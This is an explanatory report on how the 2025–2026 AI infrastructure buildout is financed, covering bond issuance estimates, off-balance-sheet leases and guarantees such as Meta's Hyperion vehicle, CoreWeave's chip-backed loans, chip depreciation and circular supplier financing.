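The AI boom looked modest relative to the economy until recently. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, which serves central banks), estimated that American spending on data centres and chip factories had reached about 1% of GDP by mid-2025. That was half the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. By November 2026 the Federal Reserve thought the pace of investment might soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom cycle, according to *美联储重磅报告* ("A major Federal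 Reserve report"; 樊, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, still put the buildout at less than half the size of the American housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP.

### Issuance

Morgan Stanley forecast that borrowers worldwide would issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Reuters' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (10 June 2026). They had issued nearly $236 billion by the end of May, or about $47 billion a month. Reaching the forecast would take about $48 billion a month for the rest of the year, almost the same pace.

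The Federal Reserve has since reported that debt issuance tied to "advanced computing" had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Morgan Stanley's figure now looks low, although the two institutions don't count the same things.

Published totals for 2026 range from under $200 billion to nearly $700 billion, mainly because some cover a few companies and others cover the whole industry. cnyes' *人工智慧領域高達五千億美元的借貸狂潮正在與Uncle Sam爭奪債券買家* ("The $500 billion AI borrowing spree is competing with Uncle Sam for bond buyers") cites a Reuters analysis of bonds from just four companies. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, gives later figures for the same four. Matt Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, whose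 funds may own the bonds he discusses.

Broader totals add neoclouds, data-centre developers and chip companies. They may also include high-yield debt, which rating agencies consider riskier than investment-grade debt. Pound Sterling Live (2026) reports Goldman's estimate, which covers all AI-related debt supply. Goldman and Morgan Stanley differ even on the 2025 total. Goldman counted $322 billion, whereas Morgan Stanley's "more than double" implies less than $285 billion.

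| Coverage | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle (cnyes) | To early July 2026 | $194 billion |
| The same four companies (Brill) | To late November 2026 | About $229 billion |
| All AI-related debt, Goldman Sachs (Pound Sterling Live) | Part of 2026 | $489 billion |
| All AI-related debt, Morgan Stanley (Reuters) | Full-year forecast from June | Nearly $570 billion |
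| Advanced computing, Federal Reserve (Lichtenberg) | To October 2026 | More than $680 billion |

Private loans cause much of the remaining confusion. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed counted public bonds and Rule 144A securities, which companies sell only to large institutions that can then trade them with one another. It left out private placements under Section 4(a)(2), in which a borrower deals directly with a few investors. The Fed's total is therefore incomplete, even though it is the highest in the table.

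All of these figures are gross, so they include bonds that replace old ones. Guy LeBas of Janney Capital estimated that American companies' outstanding bonds grow by $600 billion to $800 billion in an ordinary year, according to a late-2025 summary by AllMind. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold about $158 billion of dollar bonds in 2026, by Brill's figures. If nearly all of that was new borrowing, it would equal 20–26% of a normal year's growth.

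Advanced computing's share of investment-grade bond issuance by nonfinancial companies also rose, from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026, according to the Fed. This makes it more plausible that AI companies contribute to "all the supply" that Dalio blamed for rising interest rates, though the US government borrows far more than they do.

### The forecasts for 2027

Forecasts differ on whether issuance will rise or fall in 2027. In mid-2026 Goldman expected the four companies and Microsoft to issue $250 billion that year and $400 billion in 2027. By early December several other banks expected a decline, according to CFi.CN's *AI巨头2027年大幅减发美债 债券投资者迎来重要转机* (2026) ("AI giants to cut US bond sales sharply in 2027"). Citi forecast that the technology giants would sell over 10% fewer dollar bonds, and Barclays expected a fall of 12.3%. Bank of America predicted a drop of nearly 20% in a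 measure that includes loans and short-term debt.

AI companies could sell fewer ordinary dollar bonds and still need just as much outside money. Invesco expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027, the same year in which those banks expect fewer bonds. The companies could cover the gap by selling shares, borrowing in other currencies, leasing more buildings or drawing on cash they have already raised. They could also sell convertible bonds, which the buyer can exchange for shares. Amazon had just sold $13 billion of these.

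### Debt outstanding

The Fed estimates that outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing exceeded $1.1 trillion in October 2026. If that total and the $680 billion of issuance cover similar kinds of debt, more than half of the debt is less than a year old. Most of these borrowers have therefore not yet had to refinance their AI debt, so their payment record is weak evidence of how they would cope with refinancing.

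Another year of borrowing on the scale of 2026 would lift the total toward $1.8 trillion by the end of 2027, before repayments. This figure comes from simple addition, and it would be smaller if issuance falls, as Citi and Barclays expect.

AI firms also borrow from private credit funds. Aldasoro and colleagues found that outstanding loans of this kind had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of the funds' total lending, and might reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. They counted companies that a data provider labels as artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology, so some of the borrowers may have little to do with data centres. EnterpriseAM cites a UBS estimate that technology companies of all kinds had borrowed $450 billion from private funds by early 2025.

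A separate figure, $800 billion, is the total debt of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Some of this debt is unrelated to AI, since Broadcom and Oracle borrowed heavily for takeovers in earlier years. Fed governor Michael Barr said in November that the total would pass $800 billion before the end of 2026, but EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reported that it had already done so by the middle of the year.

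### Leases and guarantees

The same seven companies have promised far more than they have borrowed. The Fed counted over $1 trillion in leases they have signed that have not yet begun, and over $2 trillion in guarantees and long-term purchase contracts. None of this appears as debt on their balance sheets. The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debt and commitments of this kind total just over $4 trillion.

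Leases are growing particularly fast. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), Moody's counted $662 billion of leases that had yet to begin at the five largest hyperscalers at the end of 2025. That was more than the companies' debt, even on Moody's broader definition. PIMCO found $675 billion at the end of February 2026 and $822 billion in the next round of quarterly filings.

There are two reasons not to add these commitments to the debt totals. First, they are undiscounted sums of future payments. A lease that costs $1 billion a year for 15 years counts as $15 billion, but at an interest rate of 6% it equals a debt of $9.7 billion today. Second, some guarantees will never cost anything, because the company pays only if something goes wrong.

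Second, adding developers' debts to their tenants' lease commitments can count the same building twice. A developer that signs a 15-year lease with Microsoft can use the promised rent to get a construction loan. The loan appears among the developer's debts and the lease among Microsoft's commitments, but the same rent pays for both.

### From cash flow to debt

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had historically carried much less debt relative to their assets than other American companies, according to a January 2026 bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues. By the time of the bulletin, the five companies' free cash flow had fallen below their capital spending.

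The BIS comparison means that capital spending was absorbing more than half of the companies' operating cash flow. They could still cover it from that cash, but by a shrinking margin. For example, a company with $100 of operating cash flow and $60 of capital spending has $40 of free cash flow, which is less than its capital spending even though it paid for all of that spending from operations.

In 2026 some of them lost that margin. Alphabet generated about $165 billion in cash from operations in 2025, or 1.8 times its capital spending of $91 billion. By the quarter that Duprey describes, its cash from operations covered only 87% of capital spending. Meta's covered capital spending about 1.6 times in 2025 and barely covered it in the later quarter. Amazon already had a smaller margin in 2025, when it generated about $140 billion from operations and had $11 billion left after investment.

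Invesco forecasts a $200 billion shortfall for hyperscalers in 2027. If they invest $870 billion to $1 trillion that year, as other forecasts suggest, cash from operations would cover roughly 77–80% of the total. This estimate is rough because the forecasts may not cover the same companies. But it suggests that even at the low point, hyperscalers would pay for most of their investment themselves.

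The rest of the industry relies much more on outside financing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from external financing, mostly debt. Brill expects the hyperscalers' borrowing needs to start falling in 2028 and their free cash flow to turn positive by 2029, as spending growth slows and income rises. Forecasters have so far underestimated the spending, so both changes could easily happen later.

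### The borrowers

Minutes of the New York Fed's May 2026 meeting with outside advisers distinguish "pure-play AI companies" from other borrowers (New York Fed, 2026). These companies need a lot of capital because they are under pressure to establish or defend a market position. A pure-play company might not survive a delay in building, while a hyperscaler could slow down and still have a profitable business.

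The table below compares the main kinds of borrower. Debt means bonds and loans, but not leases. The debt figures are from different dates, and the older ones understate what companies owe after borrowing more in 2026, so the second column gives their bond sales that year where Brill reports them. The credit ratings are S&P's at the end of 2025. AAA is the highest, and anything below BBB− is high yield.

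| Borrower | Bonds sold in 2026 | Debt | Cash flow from operations | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | None | $43 billion (June 2025) | $136 billion (year to June 2025) | AAA |
| Alphabet | About $80 billion | $47 billion (end of 2025) | $165 billion (2025) | AA+ |
| Amazon | About $99 billion | $66 billion (end of 2025) | $140 billion (2025) | AA |
| Meta | $25 billion | $84 billion (2026) | $116 billion (2025) | AA− |
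| Oracle | $25 billion | $108 billion (November 2025) | $22 billion (year to November 2025) | BBB |
| CoreWeave, a neocloud | Not in Brill's list | $19 billion (September 2025) | $0.7 billion (one quarter of 2026) | B+ |
| Data-centre developers | $58 billion in part of 2026 (PIMCO) | No group total | No group total | Investment grade to high yield |
| OpenAI, an AI developer | Not in Brill's list | Mostly funded by shares | Loss of about $14 billion projected for 2026 (Bahure, in *The economics of the AI boom*) | None public |
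| xAI, an AI developer | Not in Brill's list | $5 billion raised in mid-2025 | Spending exceeded income in 2025 | None public |

Debt divided by yearly operating cash flow is a crude measure of the burden. Alphabet, including its 2026 bonds, owes less than ten months' worth of its 2025 cash flow. Amazon owes about fourteen months' worth, and Oracle roughly six years' worth. CoreWeave's old debt figure equals seven years' worth at the quarterly rate in the table, and the true number must be higher because the company has kept spending more than it earns.

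Oracle is often counted among the hyperscalers, but its finances are closer to those of the companies in the middle of the table. It is building on a similar scale to the hyperscalers with about a seventh of Alphabet's cash flow, and a two-step downgrade from BBB would take it into high yield. Fewer investors could then lend to it, because some funds and insurers can own little or no high-yield debt.

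Developers build data centres and rent them to technology companies. Their credit ratings vary widely because they depend heavily on the tenant. PIMCO's $58 billion figure covers data-centre bonds of both classes but excludes bank loans and private credit, which probably make up a large part of what developers borrow.

AI developers, which make the models, have mainly raised money by selling shares. Bahure puts OpenAI's total at more than $170 billion. Elon Musk's xAI borrowed earlier and at high rates, including 12.5% on some of its 2025 debt. It merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, so its lenders' chances of repayment now depend partly on how far SpaceX supports that debt.

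### The case for calm

Most of the money goes to companies that can afford the debt. Brill calculates that hyperscalers' debt rose by $365 billion after the end of 2024, only slightly more than the $323 billion rise in their yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). He cites projections that EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double it and leave room for further borrowing.

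Fed staff made a similar point in minutes from early 2026, quoted by Briefly, writing that low debt at most technology firms suggested they had "the capacity to accommodate such growth" in borrowing. Ma (2026) reported in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* that staff were more concerned about share prices. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in August that companies with high earnings were managing the increase in borrowing and that he was "not as worried" about the risk to financial stability, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026).

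Lenders seemed willing to fund the buildout, at least at first. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, investors placed orders for $125 billion, according to IESE Insight. Around the same time, Goldman estimated that the hyperscalers other than Oracle could in theory borrow another $700 billion.

The companies can also point to signed customer contracts. At the end of 2025, Microsoft reported about $625 billion of contracted future revenue from business customers. Amazon and Alphabet each reported around $240 billion for their cloud businesses, and Oracle had reported $523 billion a month earlier. Together these backlogs came to more than $1.6 trillion. AI revenue was also growing quickly. OpenAI's rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to an annual rate above $20 billion by the end of 2025.

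This argument is strong for Microsoft and Alphabet. EBITDA makes their finances look somewhat healthier than they are, because it leaves out depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out or becoming outdated. Depreciation is one of the largest real costs for a company that must replace its chips every few years. The companies also can't use the same earnings both to build new data centres and to repay old loans. But these companies could cut their investment if lenders withdrew, and most of their cash flow would then be available for debt payments.

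### What the backlog is worth

The argument is much less reassuring about companies lower in the table, because a few customers account for so much of the backlog. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's contracted revenue at the end of 2025, or about $280 billion. By Bahure's figures, it has also committed about $300 billion to Oracle. If Oracle's backlog includes all of that, OpenAI accounted for more than half of Oracle's total and more than a third of the $1.6 trillion.

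Bahure puts OpenAI's commitments to suppliers at $1.15 trillion over about ten years, and EnterpriseAM puts them at more than $1.4 trillion. The lower figure averages $115 billion a year, over five times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The $170 billion OpenAI has raised from shareholders would cover about a year and a half of that spending. Some of those shareholders are also its suppliers, which makes demand for their products look more independent of their investment than it is.

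OpenAI could still meet its commitments. Its revenue more than tripled in a year, the payments are probably smaller in the early years, and it might renegotiate some of them. But the lender to an Oracle data centre depends on that growth continuing for years, and earns only interest if it does. If OpenAI fell short, several developers and cloud companies would lose income together. Even lenders who had spread their money across many projects would be exposed, because those projects rely on the same tenant.

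The damage would depend on whether another customer wanted the computers. The New York Fed's advisers described a worldwide shortage of computing capacity in May 2026, and during such a shortage a landlord could replace a failed tenant fairly easily. Finding a replacement would be much harder if the tenant had failed because overall demand for AI had fallen short, since other customers would be cutting back too.

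The Fed warned that large technology companies may absorb the losses of smaller ones through guarantees, leases and shareholdings, which would protect some lenders to weak borrowers. It also warned that the large companies' exposure may far exceed the debt on their balance sheets, so Alphabet's or Microsoft's low debt is an incomplete measure of what either could lose on AI.

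## How AI loans are arranged and who must repay them

How much lenders can lose on a data centre loan depends on who borrowed the money and whether anyone guaranteed the building's value. Suppose $1 billion of borrowed money pays for a data centre that turns out to be worth $600 million. A company that borrowed in its own name still owes the whole $1 billion and must repay it from its other income. If the borrower was a separate company that owns only the building, the lenders can sell the building, but they lose $400 million. If the tenant had guaranteed that the building would be worth at least $900 million, the tenant pays $300 million and the lenders lose $100 million.

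These outcomes depend mostly on the degree of recourse. Under full recourse, the parent company owes the entire shortfall. Under limited recourse, it owes money only in circumstances listed in the contract. A non-recourse lender has no claim beyond the pledged asset and the income it produces.

AI companies and their landlords borrow in six main ways. Several of these methods use a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it.

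| Form | Who borrows | What the borrower pledges | Where repayment comes from | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond | The technology company | Usually nothing | All the company's income | Its shareholders |
| Loan against a lease | A special-purpose vehicle | The building and the lease | Rent | The vehicle's owners |
| Construction loan | A developer's project company | The site, the unfinished building and usually a signed lease | A new long-term loan on completion | The developer |
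| Chip-backed loan | A neocloud's subsidiary | Chips and customer contracts | Customers' payments for computing | The neocloud |
| Asset-backed security | A vehicle that owns finished data centres | The buildings and leases | Rent from several tenants | The vehicle's owner, then holders of junior notes |
| Supplier finance | The supplier's customer | Often the equipment | The customer's revenue or new funding | The customer's shareholders, who may include the supplier |

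### Bonds that rely on the whole company

At the end of March 2026, Meta owed $58.75 billion on "fixed-rate senior unsecured notes". These bonds have no collateral, but their holders have a claim on Meta as a whole, including its advertising business, so one failed data centre would hardly affect them.

CoreWeave sold the same kind of bond in April 2026. The sale raised $2.75 billion at 9.75% interest, due in 2031, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), a law firm that advised the company. But many of CoreWeave's chips belong to subsidiaries that have pledged them to other lenders. If the company failed, those lenders would take the chips and the customers' payments, and the bondholders would share what remained.

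That difference greatly affects the return lenders demand. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the company's filings, reported that the 2031 bonds yielded 17.9% on 25 November. At the time, CoreWeave expected to pay 7–7.5% on its next chip-backed loan. CoreWeave therefore has no single borrowing rate, and a low rate on one of its loans is poor evidence that lenders trust the company.

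### Meta's Hyperion vehicle

In October 2025, Meta and funds run by the asset manager Blue Owl Capital formed a joint venture to build and own Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. According to Meta (2025), Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta holds 20%, and they agreed to cover about $27 billion of costs in the same proportions. The money pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not for the chips, which tenants of such buildings normally buy themselves.

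Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings to the joint venture, and Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion in cash at closing.

Beignet Investor, a special-purpose vehicle, issued $27.3 billion of debt, which S&P Global Ratings rates A+ (*Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*), one step below Meta's own AA−. Blue Owl contributed $2.5 billion of equity, according to TipRanks' *A Behind-the-Scenes Look at How Meta Raised $30 Billion*, so bondholders supplied more than 90% of the combined sum. The debt is larger than Blue Owl's $21.6 billion share of the building costs, probably because interest is due for several years before any rent arrives.

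Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029. Each lease lasts four years, and Meta can renew it for a total of up to 20 years. Bisnow noted that hyperscale leases usually run for at least ten years. The first four years' rent comes to about $12.31 billion, or $3.1 billion a year. A borrower repaying $27.3 billion in equal yearly payments over 20 years at 6.5% interest would pay about $2.5 billion a year, so the rent looks sufficient to repay the bonds if Meta stays for the full 20 years. After four years, though, a borrower on that schedule would still owe about $24 billion.

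Meta also carries much of the construction risk. findvalue23's summary in *Study* of S&P's report lists two protections for the bondholders. Meta must pay full rent from June 2029 even if the buildings are late, in return for credits it recovers gradually, and it must cover costs above 105% of the budget.

To make up for the short leases, Meta gave a residual value guarantee. This is a tenant's promise to pay the landlord if the lease ends and the property is then worth less than an agreed threshold. For a threshold K and a property value V on the day the tenant leaves, the payment is

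payment = K − V if V is below K, and nothing otherwise

For Hyperion, K starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the bond issue, and declines over time. The starting amount suggests that the parties sized it to protect the bondholders. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation and applies only if Meta ends or declines to renew a lease and certain other conditions hold. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

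Meta owes only rent while it remains a tenant. When it leaves, the residual value guarantee can require Meta to pay only if the campus has lost value. A guarantee of the debt itself would oblige Meta to pay whenever Beignet missed a payment.

### Why the debt is missing from Meta's balance sheet

American accounting rules require a company to include a vehicle's debts in its own accounts if it bears a significant part of the vehicle's gains or losses and directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's results. Meta manages the construction, will manage the property and will be the only tenant. But it concluded that the activity that most affects the results is finding new tenants or buyers if it leaves, and that it doesn't direct that activity.

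Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this but listed it as a critical audit matter, an area where the audit depended on difficult judgment. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) quotes EY describing the work as "especially challenging".

A tenant counts rent for a renewal period only if renewal is "reasonably certain", which means a likelihood above 70% according to Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). It records a liability for the guarantee only if a payment is "probable". Meta considers a payment under the guarantee not probable, so it has recorded no liability for it.

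Meta will either renew the lease and owe more rent, or leave and perhaps owe a large payment under the guarantee. Neither outcome is likely enough to meet its own test for inclusion in the accounts, so Meta can leave out both. Moody's objects to this, and David Gonzales, one of the two analysts behind its report, told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction".

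S&P relies on a third possibility, that Meta leaves but the campus is worth more than the threshold, so Meta owes nothing. According to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), S&P counts none of the guarantee as Meta's debt because an independent appraisal put the campus well above the threshold. But Meta is most likely to leave in a slump, when a new tenant would be hard to find, and an appraisal from 2025 cannot establish what the campus would sell for then.

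Meta disclosed in its accounts that, as of the end of March 2026, it could lose at most $45.99 billion from the venture. That figure includes the $12.31 billion of rent, the guarantee at its full threshold of about $28 billion, and the $2.37 billion recorded value of Meta's stake. The remaining $3.3 billion or so is for construction costs that Meta has yet to fund. Meta would come close to losing the full amount only if it paid four years' rent for a campus that then proved worthless, and by then the guarantee's threshold would have declined somewhat. The dispute is about how much of this sum investors should treat as debt.

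Small differences in a lease contract can determine whether a company must report the debt on its balance sheet. SpaceX reports $12.9 billion of debt for chips it leases from Valor Equity Partners because the terms of those leases failed the test for keeping them off its balance sheet.

The Straits Times opinion article *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026) likens Hyperion to the off-balance-sheet risks of 2008. The comparison holds for disclosure, but Hyperion can't suffer the kind of run that brought down vehicles in 2007 and 2008. Those vehicles had bought long-term assets with loans they had to renew every few weeks or months, and lenders stopped renewing them. Hyperion's bonds have a term of about 24 years.

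Meta used the structure again in July 2026, when it announced a $14 billion campus in El Paso, Texas, with funds managed by BlackRock (Meta, 2026). The ownership split and lease terms match Hyperion's, and the $13 billion guarantee threshold again slightly exceeds the $12.5 billion debt. IFR's columnist had doubted that the Hyperion deal could serve as a template because another auditor might reject such a close call, and that doubt still applies to companies with other auditors. Also in July 2026, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* that Meta was expanding its plans for Hyperion, so the original $27 billion figure no longer covers the whole site.

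### Construction loans and asset-backed securities

Many developers have no company like Meta to guarantee the building's value. A developer's project company typically signs up a tenant, takes out a construction loan and draws the money in stages as the work proceeds. It earns no rent during construction, so the interest is paid from the loan or by the developer. Once the tenant moves in, the developer replaces the loan with cheaper long-term debt. The construction lender bears the risk of delays and, once the building is finished, the risk that the developer can't refinance.

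A strong tenant reduces these risks but doesn't remove them, because its promise to pay rent is of limited use to a lender if the developer can't finish the building. In September 2026 Oracle sent a notice to the developer of its Jupiter campus in New Mexico, seeking to postpone payments if the campus missed its 2028 date. Oracle relied on a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond anyone's control intervene. Cape Fear Advisors cites a *Financial Times* report that traders quoted the $18 billion of loans tied to the campus at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Oracle said that such notices do not by themselves establish a delay. The same month, CleanSpark had to offer investors big concessions to finance a site for Meta, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

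An owner of several finished data centres can put them into one vehicle and sell asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from the pooled rents. The vehicle usually issues senior and junior notes, and pays the senior holders first. Suppose it owns buildings worth $100 million and has issued $60 million of senior notes and $10 million of junior notes. If the buildings sell for $65 million, the owner loses its $30 million stake, the junior holders lose $5 million and the senior holders lose nothing. If they sell for $55 million, the junior holders also lose everything and the senior holders lose $5 million.

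Pooling protects investors against the failure of one tenant, but much less against a slump that hits every tenant at once. These securities also commonly rely on the owner refinancing them after five to seven years, although their final maturity is decades away. If the owner doesn't refinance by then, the interest rate rises and the rent that would have gone to the owner goes to investors instead.

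### A CoreWeave loan against chips

On 30 March 2026 a CoreWeave subsidiary arranged to borrow up to $8.5 billion, mainly to buy AI chips and related equipment for one customer contract. The terms appear in CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. The public version omits the customer's name, but press reports identify it as Meta.

The subsidiary draws on the loan as it needs equipment, until June 2027 at the latest. It installs the chips, the customer pays for the computing, and the lenders take what they are due from those payments before CoreWeave gets the rest. The subsidiary must repay the loan in full by 31 March 2032. It has pledged substantially all its assets, and CoreWeave has pledged its ownership of the subsidiary, so the lenders could take over the whole operation instead of repossessing the chips.

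The lenders could choose a floating or a fixed rate. The floating rate is 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, the market rate for overnight loans backed by US Treasury bonds. The fixed rate is two percentage points above a Treasury yield, or about 5.9% when the loan closed, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion*. At 5.9%, interest on the first draw of roughly $7.5 billion would be about $440 million a year before any principal is repaid.

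Lenders get their principal back over the life of the loan rather than all at once in 2032. The filing gives an average life of 3.14 years, which is how long the average borrowed dollar stays outstanding. Equal monthly repayments over six years would give an average of 3.04 years, so the actual schedule must be fairly close to that. This protects lenders as the chips lose value each year.

From mid-2027 the subsidiary must also keep a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.15. The ratio is the project's cash income divided by the interest and principal due over the same period. At 1.15, there is $115 of income for every $100 due, so income could fall by 13% and still cover the payments. If the ratio falls below the minimum, the lenders can step in before the subsidiary misses a payment.

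Lenders can seek repayment from CoreWeave itself only in the case of certain "bad acts", which in contracts of this type usually means conduct such as fraud or diverting the project's money. A customer's failure to pay wouldn't count. Even so, the loan received investment-grade ratings, while S&P rated CoreWeave B+, well below investment grade.

CoreWeave's next two chip-backed loans had weaker customers or shorter contracts. CoreWeave's May *Form 8-K* (2026) and its press release describing the customers give the terms of the May loan. CoreWeave (2026) announced the August loan, and Cape Fear Advisors details its guarantee.

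| | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum loan | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Customers | Reportedly Meta | Two large companies rated below investment grade | A mixed group, with contracts averaging three years |
| Interest above SOFR | 2.25 points | 4.50 points | 5.50 points |
| Recourse to CoreWeave | "Bad acts" only | Full | Full |
| Minimum coverage ratio | 1.15 | 1.35 | Not announced |

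The loan with the least recourse carried the lowest interest rate. Evidently the lenders valued a strong customer more than a guarantee from CoreWeave.

Repayment still depends on CoreWeave providing the capacity it has sold. The company describes 98% of its revenue as take-or-pay, which means customers must pay for the capacity they reserve even if they don't use it. But they owe nothing for capacity that CoreWeave fails to provide. Cape Fear Advisors found that Meta's contract entitles it to a refund of prepaid fees after a long enough delay. A serious breach by CoreWeave would also let the lenders stop cash from leaving the subsidiary. SpaceX's chip lease with a company managed by Apollo is reportedly much stricter, because SpaceX must pay even if the equipment breaks down.

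As of late November 2026, CoreWeave had disclosed no such refund or cash stoppage and said it was meeting its loan conditions. It was preparing another loan of about $4.5 billion, backed by a Meta contract. It expected to pay 7–7.5% interest, 1.15 to 1.65 percentage points more than on Meta's own five-year bonds, a modest premium for the risk that CoreWeave fails to deliver.

### How fast chips lose value

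An AI chip can stop being worth running years before it breaks. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour when new, and competition from better chips halves that price every two years. It earns $1.50 an hour after two years, 75 cents after four and about 38 cents after six. If electricity and space cost 40 cents an hour, its owner should switch it off shortly before it is six years old. Faster progress shortens the chip's profitable life, and a shortage of computing lengthens it.

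Moody's puts the useful life of the key technology in data centres at four to six years. Some investors think companies overstate it. Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, estimated in November 2025 that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He pointed out that Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every two to three years, but a chip can keep earning money long after a better one comes out. Better evidence for his view is that Amazon cut the accounting life of some servers from six years to five in January 2025, citing the pace of AI development. That same month, however, Meta lengthened the accounting life of some of its servers to five and a half years.

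CoreWeave has the most direct evidence that chips keep their value. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that its 2020-generation chips were fully booked and that it had signed a new customer for a batch of 2022-generation chips at about 95% of the original price. The August 2026 loan runs for five years although its customer contracts average three, so the lenders accepted that CoreWeave would need new contracts for the chips before the loan ended. By November, CoreWeave was charging more than $40 million per megawatt a year on short contracts, compared with $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years.

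All of this comes from a company that owns many chips, and it dates from a worldwide shortage of computing power. The lenders' behaviour is more informative but mixed. They accepted the August loan's renewal risk but charged one percentage point more than in May. High prices on short contracts also suggest that customers are unwilling to commit to them for long.

In the first quarter of 2026, Meta recorded $4.38 billion of depreciation on servers and network equipment that had cost about $102 billion (the average for the quarter), which implies a useful life of nearly six years. If the equipment actually lasted only three years, depreciation would rise by about $4 billion a quarter. Meta would still be very profitable, since its net income that quarter was $26.8 billion, but a neocloud with thin profits and six-year loans might not survive the same correction.

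### If the tenant leaves and the chips are nearly worthless

Suppose that by 2033 demand for AI has disappointed, Meta has declined to renew its Hyperion leases after the first four years, and the chips on the site have lost 80% of their value. Meta bears the loss on any chips it bought. The bondholders never had a claim on those chips, so their concern is the campus.

If the guarantee threshold has declined to $25 billion and the campus is worth $10 billion, Meta owes the $15 billion difference. Together with the proceeds from selling the campus, that is enough to repay the roughly $24 billion still outstanding in the earlier example, provided the contracts require bondholders to be paid before the owners. If the campus were worth nothing, Meta would owe the full $25 billion. The bondholders are therefore relying mainly on Meta's ability to pay, and $15 billion is about 13% of its 2025 operating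 cash flow. Meta's shareholders would bear most of the loss, much as if Meta had borrowed the money itself.

This protection has gaps. Meta's payment depends on the campus's estimated fair value, which may be higher than any real offer. If appraisers valued the campus at $18 billion and the best buyer paid $12 billion, Meta would owe only $7 billion and the bondholders would be about $5 billion short. The guarantee also ends after 16 years of operation, around 2045, while the bonds run until about 2049. On the example's repayment schedule, bondholders would still be owed $8.5 billion when the guarantee ended.

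Ordinary expiry of the customer contract should not leave CoreWeave's March loan unpaid, because CoreWeave says the contracts behind its loans before August last until the debt matures. The contracts behind the August loan end before then. In a simplified loan of that type, the lenders advance $100 million against chips that cost $125 million, and the subsidiary repays $20 million a year for five years. If the customers leave after three years, $40 million is still owed. If the chips have lost 80% of their value by then, they sell for $25 million and the lenders are $15 million short. The lenders would be $75 million short if the subsidiary had paid only interest until then.

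The lenders have full recourse, so they can claim the $15 million from CoreWeave. But a slump that left these machines idle would probably have hit CoreWeave's other customers too, and lenders to its other subsidiaries might be making similar claims, so CoreWeave's guarantee is worth least when lenders are most likely to need it. Meta's guarantee is much less exposed to this problem because most of Meta's income comes from advertising. If the lenders had recourse only for "bad acts", as in the March loan, they would have to bear the $15 million themselves, or keep the chips and hope to rent them out for more than a quick sale would bring.

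### Circular financing

Suppliers also fund the companies that buy from them. In November 2025, for example, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in the AI developer Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. Critics call such deals circular financing because part of the supplier's money comes back as revenue.

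The International Monetary Fund reviewed 14 of these transactions in October 2026. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) puts the total since 2023 at about $300 billion of equity investments and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments, or 68 cents of funding for every dollar of promised purchases. The purchases stretch over years, and the customers may also use the money for salaries, research or other suppliers, so the ratio does not mean that 68% of the revenue is fictitious.

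As an example of the danger, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit, and still owns $10 billion of the customer's shares. If its stock trades at 25 times yearly profit and investors expect the sale to recur every year, the deal could add $175 billion to its market value. If the customer fails, the chipmaker loses the $3 billion it spent making the chips, but its shareholders may lose far more as investors lower their profit expectations.

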